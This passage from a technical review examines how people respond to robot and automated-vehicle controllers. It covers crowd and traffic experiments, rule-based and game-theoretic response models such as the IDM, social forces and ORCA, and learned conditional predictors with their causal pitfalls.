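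*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared the paths of 28 people under four robot strategies, using nine measures that included minimum clearance, variation in speed and time spent standing still. On average, people accelerated more around the robot that signalled its destination, and around the plain version, than around any of the three that signalled a passing side. The amount of unnecessary turning in people's paths did not differ significantly, so a team that measured only turning would have missed the response. The nine measures are candidates for the numerator of the ratio.

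All five controllers in the hallway assumed that people would move at constant velocity, so their predictions were inaccurate when people accelerated. A margin calibrated with the smoothest version might therefore have been too small for the plain one.

One comparison of three robot controllers, *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2023), found no significant difference between them on any measure. Six people walked across a lobby with no robot, with a robot that drove in a straight line regardless of them, and with a robot using each of two controllers that anticipated collisions. When the walkers and the robot started from opposite sides, people took 10.5 seconds on average without a robot and between 11.4 and 12.3 seconds with one. With six people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The robot was also only 42 cm tall and no faster than 0.5 m/s, and people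 had more room to avoid it in the 6 m wide lobby than in the hallway.

### Pedestrians in front of automated vehicles

Matching is harder at the roadside. *Wait or cross* (2026) lists more than a dozen factors that affect whether a pedestrian accepts a gap in traffic, including age, luggage, group size, the number of lanes, the weather and the vehicle's speed. Engineers cannot change the speed without changing something else.

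According to the studies reviewed in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), people are more likely to cross the longer a vehicle will take to arrive. Some studies also found that, for the same time to arrival, people cross more often in front of faster vehicles, possibly because those vehicles are further away. The measured effect of speed can therefore reverse depending on whether a test starts the cars at the same distance or at the same time to arrival. If the cars start 40 m away, the pedestrian has 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h, so fewer people should cross in front of the faster car. If they start 4 seconds from arrival, they are 33 m and 56 m away, and more people may cross in front of the faster one.

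The longer pedestrians wait, the shorter the gaps they accept. A controller that hesitates at every crossing may lengthen the wait and so make them bolder. If engineers compare only pedestrians who have waited equally long, they leave out this effect. To include it, they should match pedestrians at the moment they arrive at the kerb.

*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports 224 encounters between ten participants and an automated vehicle on a fixed track. Some participants consistently stopped for the vehicle, while others disregarded its path even when it gave a warning, so an average response would describe few of them. The analysis left out three encounters in which the vehicle had to stop for pedestrians or other obstacles. That may suit a study of typical behaviour, but a team looking for the maximum sensitivity should examine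 those three first.

### Drivers in simulators and on test roads

Drivers may respond to what they believe about a vehicle as well as to how it moves. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of belief separately, on a quiet road in the Netherlands. The same professional driver drove the same car in both conditions and tried to drive it the same way, but in one condition the car carried a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he kept his hands low on the wheel. The 18 participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it appeared to be automated and, after overtaking it, moved back into its lane closer in front of it.

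The design isolates the effect of the label, so the result does not show how people would respond to a change of controller. It does mean that engineers should run matched encounters with the sensors and markings that the final vehicle will carry. For safety, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would have pulled out in front of the approaching car, instead of actually pulling out. People may be bolder with a gesture than with their own car.

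Drivers' responses can also cancel out in an average. Soni and colleagues cite a test with ten drivers in which those who trusted automated vehicles followed them closely, sceptics kept further back and neutral drivers treated them like ordinary cars. In the simulator study *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, over 90% of participants changed their behaviour significantly, but in different ways. Engineers should therefore calculate each person's change before averaging, which requires each person to meet both controllers.

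The truck experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that overall behaviour can change without anyone driving differently. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the time that drivers spent following at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks at every share, and the time they spent behind one rose from 8% to 48%. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change, so the fall is not evidence that the trucks made them more careful.

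A simulator makes this kind of analysis possible because researchers can control and repeat the traffic. They can also test encounters that would be too dangerous on a road. The measured sizes of the responses are less reliable. Chen and colleagues used a virtual-reality headset, and they cite a review in which people wearing such headsets judged distances to be, on average, about three-quarters of the intended distance. They conclude that simulator results are best for relative comparisons, such as between two kinds of vehicle. A sensitivity in metres per m/s is an absolute value, so a team should measure it again with real vehicles before basing a margin on it.

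On a test track, engineers can script encounters between real vehicles at real distances, but participants know that someone is watching and that the researchers will try to keep them safe. On public roads, people have their own reasons to hurry or wait. The operator cannot choose whom its cars encounter there, but it can choose which controller each car runs.

### A fleet that changed its driving style

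In 2025, people could observe such a change in Waymo's robotaxis. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) added that they would now cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck. In an interview broadcast by APR (2025), Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said that Waymo had deliberately made its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

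These reports document the change in the cars but include no measurements of how pedestrians or other drivers behaved before and after it, so they don't show whether people responded. Waymo does expect some response to its cars' movements. Its head of design, Ryan Powell, told Michigan Public (2024) that a car may edge forward at an intersection to signal that it is about to turn.

To measure how people respond to new driving software, an operator could install it on a random half of the cars and run both versions on the same streets for several weeks. Any systematic difference in how people behave around the two halves would then come from the software. Comparing the months before and after an update would not isolate this effect, because the weather, the traffic and the size of the fleet change as well.

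### Immediate responses and learning

Splitting the fleet this way measures pedestrians' immediate response but misses most of what they learn. Pedestrians meet both versions and cannot tell them apart. If they discover that robotaxis have become pushier, they will probably be more cautious around all of them, and comparing the two halves of the fleet will not reveal this change. To detect learning, the operator would have to update whole cities at different times and compare them.

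For a single robot, engineers can keep the controller fixed and compare, at the same place and in the same week, people who meet it every day with people who have never seen it. The two groups may differ in other ways, so it's better to choose at random who meets the robot early and who meets it later.

There is little evidence on what people learn over weeks. The game-theoretic models of crossing described in the next section suggest that people will learn to step out in front of a car that always yields, but the hallway and truck experiments were too short to test this. Participants in the hallway study spent at most 40 minutes in the laboratory, and drivers in the truck experiment spent about 65 minutes. The cafeteria trials lasted about three months, and regular diners may have met the robot many times. However, Trautman and colleagues broke their results down by planner and crowd density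 but not by week, so the results do not show whether people came to treat the robot differently.

An operator can check whether a sensitivity estimate is still current by repeating the original matched encounters every few weeks, with both controllers and with people who live or work nearby. If people's paths under the old controller have changed, they have learned something or conditions have changed. If the difference in paths between the two controllers has also changed, the estimate is out of date.

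## Modelling the response with rules and games

Measured sensitivities cover only the encounters a team has tried, but a planner needs a response model that covers every plan it considers. The simplest response models are hand-written rules with a few parameters. Game-theoretic models give each person a goal and compute what somebody with that goal would do.

### Following a car

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives the acceleration of a driver behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, where they used it to simulate jams on German motorways. In its usual form,

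$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

The driver has speed $v$ and wants to drive at $v_0$. The gap to the vehicle ahead is $s$, and it is closing at speed $\Delta v$. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows when the driver is catching up. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate.

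If the ego car is the vehicle ahead, its plan determines $s$ and $\Delta v$, so the formula predicts how the driver behind will respond to each plan. Suppose that driver is travelling at 15 m/s, with $v_0 = 20$ m/s, $T = 1.5$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $a = 1.5$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s². If the ego car pulls in 24.5 m ahead at the same speed, the driver slows at 0.5 m/s². If it pulls in 12 m ahead at the same speed, the driver brakes at 5.2 m/s². If it pulls in 12 m ahead and is 3 m/s slower, the formula gives braking of 13.6 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

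A driver simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) avoids collisions because the formula does not limit braking and includes no reaction time. A planner that relies on the model will therefore treat cutting in as safe almost anywhere. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) warns that this built-in safety makes the IDM unsuitable for evaluating driving safety, and *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (2023) notes that without a reaction time the model resembles adaptive cruise control more than a human driver. Designers can make crashes possible in the model by capping the braking and adding a reaction time.

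One Lipschitz constant may not cover every encounter, because in the formula braking becomes more sensitive to the gap as the gap shrinks. In the example, with equal speeds, braking increases by about 0.1 m/s² per metre of lost gap when the gap is 24.5 m, by 1 m/s² per metre at 12 m and by 8 m/s² per metre at 6 m. This sensitivity has an upper limit only if the ego car's controller keeps the gap above some minimum.

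The IDM does not model how a driver decides whether to let another car merge ahead. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) added this decision to simulated drivers by giving each one two random thresholds. One sets how far the merging car must move over before the driver reacts, and the other sets how far it must move over before the driver yields. A driver who has reacted but not yet yielded moves up to block the gap.

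### Walkers who push each other away

The best-known hand-written model of walking comes from Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. It treats a pedestrian as if forces were acting on them. In simplified form, a pedestrian's velocity $v$ changes as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{v_0 e - v}{\tau} + \sum_j F_j + \text{noise}.$$

The first term pulls the pedestrian back towards the desired speed $v_0$ in the desired direction $e$, over a time $\tau$ of half a second. Each $F_j$ pushes the pedestrian away from another person or a wall. For another person, the push is the downhill slope of a potential

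$$V = 2.1\, e^{-b/0.3} \ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2 ,$$

in which $b$ is an effective distance in metres. It is half the width of an ellipse that stretches along the path the other person will cover in the next two seconds. Somebody directly in that path is therefore effectively closer than somebody equally far away to the side.

If people treat a robot like another pedestrian, the ego agent's speed affects the push on them through this ellipse. For a pedestrian 1 m ahead of a robot and 0.5 m to one side of its path, the sideways push is 0.08 m/s² when the robot is standing still and 1.3 m/s², about 17 times as strong, when it is approaching at 1 m/s.

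The modelled pedestrian steps aside automatically, without considering whether the robot will stop, and the push changes gradually with position. The model therefore suits a person making room in a corridor better than one deciding whether to cross a road. Helbing and Molnár recommend it for familiar situations in which people react almost by reflex, and suggest decision theory for complex or new ones.

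### Half of the avoiding action each

Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), mentioned earlier, a robot with velocity $v_A$ that meets a person with velocity $v_B$ takes four steps:

1. Find all relative velocities that would bring the two into contact within a chosen time, such as 5 seconds.
2. If the current relative velocity $v_A - v_B$ is among them, find the smallest change $d$ that takes it out of this set.
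3. Take responsibility for half of that change, by allowing only velocities $v$ that satisfy $\big(v - (v_A + \tfrac12 d)\big)\cdot n \ge 0$, where $n$ is the direction of $d$.
4. Choose the allowed velocity closest to the preferred one.

If the person follows the same rule with the signs reversed, the relative velocity changes by at least $d$ in the right direction. The two then stay clear of each other for the chosen time.

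If the person keeps walking without adjusting, the robot's half of the change is not enough, but replanning can make up for this. In each cycle the robot makes half of the remaining change, so after four cycles it has made about 94% of the full change. At several cycles per second, that is fast enough for an encounter that begins 8 m away.

Replanning may not correct the robot's course fast enough at close range. Suppose the robot and a person are half a second from contact and need another 0.4 m of sideways separation, the person doesn't move aside, and the robot replans every quarter of a second. The robot would have to move sideways at 0.8 m/s to avoid the person without help, but it moves at half that speed and covers 0.1 m in the first quarter-second. It now needs to cover 0.3 m in the remaining quarter-second, which would take 1.2 m/s. It makes up only half of the 0.8 m/s shortfall,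 so it speeds up from 0.4 to 0.8 m/s and covers another 0.2 m. It ends up 0.1 m short, although moving at 0.8 m/s from the start would have been enough.

The designer can make the robot do all of the avoiding instead of half, so that it doesn't depend on the person to step aside. But if the person steps aside anyway, both have moved too far. Each then sees a clear path and turns back, which puts them on a collision course again. Trautman also describes this family of rules as brittle when measurements are noisy or people's direction is ambiguous.

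### Best responses and equilibria

A game-theoretic model gives each agent a reward, a number that is higher when the outcome suits that agent better. Let $u$ be the ego car's plan for the next few seconds and $h$ a human driver's plan. The car's reward $R_E(u,h)$ and the driver's reward $R_H(u,h)$ each depend on both plans, because a collision would lower both rewards.

The driver's best response is the plan with the highest reward for the driver, given the car's plan:

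$$h^*(u) = \arg\max_h R_H(u,h) .$$

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the car commits to a plan first and the driver responds to it. The car therefore chooses

$$u^* = \arg\max_u R_E\big(u, h^*(u)\big) .$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each plan is a best response to the other, so neither agent can do better by changing its plan alone. Each agent takes the other's plan as given, whereas a car acting as leader considers how the driver's plan would change with its own. The predict-then-plan design described earlier is the special case in which $h^*$ is the same for every $u$.

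### Planning through the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues applied the leader-follower form to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Their planner predicts a driver's best response to each candidate plan. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) presents this approach as an easier alternative to assuming that people compute a Nash equilibrium.

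The driver's reward was found by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make recorded behaviour close to optimal. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and closeness to other cars, with weights learned from recordings of a single driver in a simulator. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC) and assumes that the driver can foresee the car's plan over a short horizon.

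To improve its plan, the car needs to know how the driver's best response changes with it. At the best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $h$ is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial u} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial h^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial h\,\partial u} .$$

This sensitivity is like the one engineers measure in matched encounters, but computed from a model. Suppose a driver wants to drive at 30 m/s but also to match the ego car's speed, so that $R_H = -(h-30)^2 - (h-u)^2$, where $h$ is the driver's speed and $u$ is the ego car's. The best response is $h^* = (30+u)/2$, and the sensitivity is 0.5. If the ego car slows from 30 to 26 m/s, the driver slows to 28. If the driver's reward is nearly flat around its maximum, the first factor becomes very large, and a small change by the ego car can produce a large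 response.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with ten people at a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car received a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, it also received a reward for affecting the person in a particular way. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, straddled two lanes to move them to one side, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first.

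All three effects appeared and were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$ for each). The test statistics were $F(1,160) = 228.54$ for the square of the person's speed, $F(2,227) = 55.58$ for their position across the road and $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$ for who crossed first. People moved in the predicted direction, but their paths did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

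The experiment is good evidence that a simple reward model can predict the direction of a person's response. Setting a safety margin also requires predicting the size of the response, which the model did less accurately. The planner also considered only one person at a time. Its merge relied on that person braking, and the experiment took place in a simulator, where a participant who failed to brake would not get hurt.

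An optimiser will choose whatever manoeuvre scores best in its model, even one the designer would not want. In one overtaking example from *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a planner with a short horizon accelerated and then braked to stay behind the human. A version that added a game over a longer horizon tailgated until the human changed lane, and then overtook. As a partial remedy, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty to the car's objective for making the other driver worse off than under a best-case alternative. The designer still has to decide how heavily to weight that penalty.

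### Planning for everyone at once

The Nash form does not give the ego car the first move. It is usually hard to solve, but games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs have a fast solution. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, use this in an algorithm that repeats four steps:

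1. Simulate the scene with a current guess at everybody's strategy.
2. Approximate the motion around the resulting paths as linear and each agent's cost as quadratic.
3. Solve the approximate game.
4. Move each strategy a small step towards that solution.

For two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection (14 state variables in total), each round took less than 8 milliseconds and the whole solution took less than a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. In a hardware test of collision avoidance, replanning took less than 50 milliseconds.

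The computation per round grows with $N^3 n^3$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $n$ the number of state variables. Each agent adds its own state variables, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the computation by up to 64. Going from three agents to six could therefore raise the time per round to half a second.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not guarantee that the algorithm converges, though it usually did in their tests. If it does converge, the result is an equilibrium of the approximate game, but it may not be even a local equilibrium of the original game. The result also depends on the initial guess. They studied this by simulating three people swapping places in a narrow hallway, where there is more than one reasonable way to pass. A robot may compute one way to pass while the people around it are following another.

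The more recent *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees convergence by restricting the game so that both agents in every pair have the same cost for getting too close to each other. If one function adds up all the agents' own costs and counts each shared cost once, then whenever an agent lowers its cost by changing its plan, the function falls by the same amount. The function cannot fall forever, so if the agents take turns and change plans only for an improvement of more than $\varepsilon$, they stop after a finite number of changes. No agent can then improve its plan by more than $\varepsilon$ alone.

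Mai and colleagues also penalise overlap between the regions that agents could reach under bounded disturbances. Their method suits a fleet of robots that all run it and can account for one another's plans. A pedestrian does not take part in the computation, so may not act on the result even if the computation converges.

### When the other agent's goal is unknown

Most of these planners assume that the other agent's reward is known. Drivers differ, however, and the same driver behaves differently when looking at a phone. A common reply is to keep a probability, or belief, for each of several types of driver and to update it during the encounter. The update needs the probability of each action for each type, which usually comes from a noisy version of rationality:

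$$P(h \mid u, \theta) \propto e^{R_\theta(u,h)}, \qquad b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(h_t \mid u_t, \theta) .$$

Here $\theta$ is the type and $b_t(\theta)$ the belief in it. People choose actions with a higher reward more often, but not always.

How much the car learns about a driver depends on the car's own actions. Suppose it initially estimates that a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both types brake 5% of the time, so braking reveals nothing about which type the driver is. If the car edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. If the driver then brakes, the car's estimate of the probability that they are attentive rises from 50% to 82%.

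Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reward the car for reducing its uncertainty about a human driver. With this reward, the car inched forward at intersections and estimated driver types significantly better than passive observation did. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a case where passive observation is misleading, in which a car infers that a driver stuck behind it wants to go no faster than the car is going.

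Probing also changes the controller, so a margin calibrated without it may no longer hold.

Isele uses a simpler estimate in traffic so dense that the gaps may be shorter than the car. The planner starts with a 50% chance that a given driver will let the car in, then repeatedly averages this estimate with 1 if the driver is yielding or 0 if not. It looks several gaps ahead but models interaction with only one driver at a time. A full game tree for five cars with three possible actions each would have $3^5 = 243$ branches per step and over 14 million after three steps. Because the estimate can be wrong, Isele requires the car to keep a way back into its own lane, which is a form of the contingency planning covered in a later section.

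A person's willingness to give way can also change during a single encounter. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving each agent a probability distribution over paths. The wider the distribution, the more flexible the agent. The agents take turns lowering the probability of paths that are likely to collide with the others. Someone who has already moved well aside may end up with a narrow distribution, indicating little willingness to move further. Each round of this calculation is guaranteed to improve the planner's objective, but real people may still be less flexible than their distributions suggest.

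### A crossing game

Game theory can also predict what people will do once they know how a car behaves. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball argues that they could cross with impunity in front of automated cars that reliably stop, if the cars have enough distance to brake. Pedestrians would then cross at will, which would slow city traffic.

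A small example with invented payoffs shows how abrupt this change could be. A pedestrian gets $+1$ for crossing safely, 0 for waiting and $-100$ for being hit. The car yields with probability $q$, and if it doesn't yield, it hits anyone who is crossing. The expected payoff of crossing is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-100) = 101q - 100 ,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above $100/101$, or about 0.990. At $q = 0.98$ crossing is worth $-1.02$ and a rational pedestrian waits. At $q = 0.999$ it is worth $+0.90$ and the pedestrian crosses. The car's probability of yielding has risen by about two percentage points, and the share of pedestrians who cross has gone from none to all.

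The more careful car also hits more people. Nobody was hit under the old controller because nobody crossed, but now everybody crosses and the car hits one in a thousand of them.

That result depends on perfect rationality. Suppose instead that people cross with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(101q-100)})$, where a larger $\beta$ means they follow the payoffs more strictly.

| Pedestrians | Cross at $q=0.98$ | Hit per 1,000 encounters | Cross at $q=0.999$ | Hit per 1,000 encounters |
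|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0% | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Noisy, $\beta = 5$ | 0.6% | 0.1 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Noisy, $\beta = 1$ | 27% | 5.3 | 71% | 0.7 |

The new controller reduces collisions by almost 90% when $\beta = 1$ but increases them about eightfold when $\beta = 5$. Engineers who know the payoffs but not $\beta$, which measures how strictly people follow them, therefore cannot tell whether the new controller makes the street safer.

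Noise also makes the share of people who cross rise continuously with $q$. The share rises by at most $25\beta$ percentage points for each percentage point added to $q$, so the response has a Lipschitz constant, though a large one. If pedestrians were perfectly rational and identical, the response would have no Lipschitz constant because the share would jump.

Differences between people also smooth the response. If a pedestrian's loss from being hit is $L$ instead of 100, that person crosses when $L$ is less than $q/(1-q)$. Raising $q$ from 0.98 to 0.999 raises this limit from 49 to 999, so only people whose $L$ is between those values change their decision.

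All of this assumes that pedestrians know $q$. Someone who meets the old car 100 times has a 13% chance of seeing it yield every time, so people would need many encounters, or news reports, to notice the improvement. Pedestrians may therefore change their behaviour weeks after the software update, when the engineers are no longer looking for it.

### Who goes first

The example so far leaves out the car's payoffs. Suppose the car gets $+1$ for driving on while the pedestrian waits, 0 for yielding and $-100$ for a collision. The game then has two equilibria in which neither side randomizes: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. The payoffs do not determine which one will occur.

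Whichever of the car and the pedestrian commits first gets to go, because the other's best response is to yield. In Millard-Ball's account, the pedestrian has this advantage because the car cannot credibly threaten to keep going. A leader-follower planner gives the advantage to the car. It is dangerous for both to act as the leader, because the car then drives on, predicting that the pedestrian will wait, while the pedestrian steps out, expecting the car to stop.

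The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The car is indifferent between its options only if the pedestrian crosses with probability $1/101$. This probability depends only on the car's payoffs. If the designer raises the car's penalty for a collision from 100 to 1,000, it falls to $1/1001$. In this equilibrium, pedestrians would cross less often in front of a car with more reason to yield, which is the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicts.

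Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested models based on mixed equilibria against real behaviour. They linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that 32 pairs of people could meet at crossings safely. Each pair completed 40 trials, at zebra crossings and unmarked ones, with the car 3 to 7 seconds away. The researchers told both people to imagine they were late for an important meeting.

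Behaviour varied widely between pairs and did not follow the Nash equilibrium. The best model came from behavioural game theory, which allows for limited reasoning. Each modelled person forms a preference over many small steps, using samples of the payoffs and a guess at what the other person prefers. The model's error in predicting who would go first was 70% lower than a conventional game model's at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. Kalantari and colleagues also tested revised payoffs, so some of the improvement may come from those rather than from allowing for limited reasoning.

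The result supports replacing the assumption of perfect rationality with a noisier model, but the drivers in the experiment were human, and pedestrians may treat an automated car differently. A team using such a model in a planner would have to refit it to data from people facing the team's own vehicle.

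## Predicting the response with learned models

Rule-based and game-theoretic models require a designer to decide in advance how people react or what they want. Engineers can instead learn these reactions from logs of real traffic, by training a neural network to predict where each of the other agents will go over the next few seconds.

Most of these networks take only the scene history $h$ as input, meaning the map and every agent's recent movements. They estimate $p(y \mid h)$, the probability of each future path $y$ of another agent, so their prediction is the same for every plan the ego agent considers. An ego-conditioned predictor also takes a candidate path $x$ for the ego agent and estimates $p(y \mid h, x)$. A planner can use it as a response model, querying it with each candidate path to predict what the other agent would do.

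### Learning reactions from driving logs

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, present an early conditional prediction model, trained on 18 years' worth of continuous driving. They picked one vehicle at random from each recorded scene and, in 95% of training examples, gave the network the path this vehicle went on to take. The network learned to predict the paths of the surrounding vehicles. In the other 5%, they left that input empty so that the same network could also make predictions without being given the vehicle's future path.

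Comparing the two predictions gives a score for the influence of path $x$:

$$D(x) = \int p(y \mid h, x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid h, x)}{p(y \mid h)}\,dy .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how much one vehicle's path changes the prediction of another's future. It compares the prediction made knowing that path with the one made without it, and is zero if they are the same. Its average over all the paths the first vehicle might take is the mutual information between the two vehicles' futures. Tolstaya and colleagues use that average to find the cars that matter most to a planner. They removed all but a few cars from each scene and predicted the automated car's path. Keeping the highest-scoring cars gave better predictions than keeping the nearest ones, but only when they kept four or fewer.

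Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, giving the network one vehicle's future path reduced its error in predicting the other's path from 3.49 to 3.14, or 10%. This error is an average over the six most likely predicted paths, weighted by their probabilities. The error of the most accurate of the six fell by only 3%. Knowing one vehicle's path therefore helped the network mainly to judge which manoeuvre the other would make, and less to predict the manoeuvre's exact shape. On the public Argoverse dataset, the error of the most accurate path fell by only about 1%.

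The averaged score measures association, which is weaker than influence. It is the same in both directions, even when one car is following another and does all the reacting. Tolstaya and colleagues also show two cars in parallel lanes that score highly because both are braking for the same traffic light, which is the problem of shared causes described earlier. Isele accepts a similar error in his planner for dense traffic, which predicts what a driver would do if the ego car were absent and attributes any difference from that prediction to the ego car.

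### Observed paths and imposed paths

An ego-conditioned predictor can mislead a planner even if no outside factor influenced both drivers, because the ego driver in the logs was also reacting to the other driver.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 encounters in which one driver wants to join a main road ahead of a driver already on it. The network receives the scene at the start and predicts the next five seconds. In half of the encounters, the main-road driver eases off during the first two seconds for reasons unrelated to the joining car. The joining driver watches for this before deciding, and goes first 90% of the time if the main-road driver has eased off and 2% of the time otherwise. When the joining driver goes first and the main-road driver has not eased off, the main-road driver brakes 40% of the time.

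| Main-road driver | Encounters | Joining driver goes first | Main-road driver then gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Keeps speed | 500 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 454 |

In this log, main-road drivers give way to 454 of the 460 cars that go first, so a network trained on it predicts that a driver will give way 99% of the time when a car goes first. But a planner that commits to going first at the start will meet both kinds of driver equally often. All 500 drivers who ease off will give way, as will 200 of the other 500, for a total of 70%. The network therefore puts the chance that a driver won't give way at 1%, when it is actually 30% for this planner.

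Let $z$ stand for whether the main-road driver eases off. The network estimates the first of these quantities, but the planner needs the second:

$$p(y \mid h, x) = \sum_z p(y \mid h, z, x)\, p(z \mid h, x), \qquad p(y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(x)) = \sum_z p(y \mid h, z, x)\, p(z \mid h) .$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that somebody imposes the path $x$ regardless of what the other driver does. In the log, when somebody went first, the other driver had eased off 98% of the time. If the planner imposes that path, the other driver will have eased off only 50% of the time.

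The network also overstates the ego car's influence. Half of the main-road drivers would ease off anyway, and going first raises that share to 70%. The apparent rise is from 9% to 99%, where 9% is the share who eased off when the joining driver waited (50 of 540). The divergence score for going first is 0.62 when computed from the network's prediction, compared with 0.08 from the true effect.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) identified this fault in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. They wrote that a conditional predictor treats the other driver as if they knew the ego car's plan in advance. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, each 15 m from the point where their paths crossed. The human was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first, but the robot accelerated hard to 10 m/s. It would arrive after 1.75 seconds, only about an eighth of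 a second before a human who kept a steady speed. The conditional predictor predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When Tang and colleagues forced the robot to follow this path in the simulation, some humans did not yield, and those who did started braking much later than predicted.

### Reactions to moves not yet made

A driver cannot react to something the ego car has not yet done. A trained network can therefore be tested by checking that its prediction for the next two seconds does not depend on the ego car's path after that.

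Tang and colleagues applied this test to Trajectron++, a predictor that accepts an ego path, using a public dataset of recorded traffic. They divided the ego car's six-second path into three equal parts and used Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, to measure how much each part improved the predictions for the first two seconds. The last four seconds of the path accounted for about 40% of the improvement in predicted position at the two-second mark. The leak came from one input that fed the whole ego path into the network's estimate of the other agents' intentions. Blocking that input reduced the contribution of the last four seconds to almost zero.

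On recorded data, the repaired network improved a likelihood-based measure of accuracy by only 5% over a network with no ego path, compared with 13% for the original. The leaked information helps to predict a log because the recorded ego driver's later moves reveal what the other driver did, so ranking networks by their accuracy on logs favours the faulty one. The network built by Tolstaya and colleagues also encodes the whole ego path before it predicts anything, so some of its 10% gain may come from the same leak.

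Engineers can prevent the leak by having the network predict one short step at a time, basing each agent's next move only on what everyone has done so far. In the merging example, such a network would predict that half the drivers ease off regardless of the plan, and would get the correct 70%.

In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) simulate the next ten seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, moving the ego car along its plan and every other vehicle according to a learned driver model. They trained that model to behave in ways a second network could not distinguish from real driving. Its simulated traffic was much more plausible than that of a model trained to copy recorded actions, with 0.65% of vehicles colliding compared with 10.6%. But it predicted the positions of individual cars only slightly better, with a typical error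 after ten seconds of 13.6 m, against 14.4 m for the copying model.

Hidden causes can still bias a network that predicts step by step. If the main-road driver waves the other car in and the wave is missing from the log, the network will overstate the effect of going first. Comparing matched encounters in which the ego car follows a scripted path would reveal the error. Tang and colleagues regard correct timing as only a basic requirement and recommend that planners also detect plans unlike any in the training data.

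### Choosing among plans

The simplest planner with an ego-conditioned predictor generates candidate paths, predicts how the others will react to each one, and chooses the path with the lowest cost. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, generate 10 to 30 candidates by combining target speeds with lane changes. They learn from human driving how to weight speed, comfort and safety in the cost function. Running the predictor on the candidates one at a time took 928 milliseconds, and running it on all of them together took 145, compared with 68 for a predictor that doesn't take the ego path as input.

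For some unusual plans, the network predicted that other cars would not react and would drive straight into the ego car's path. Huang and colleagues expect the planner to reject such plans. This error makes the car too cautious, unlike the error in the merging example, which makes it too bold.

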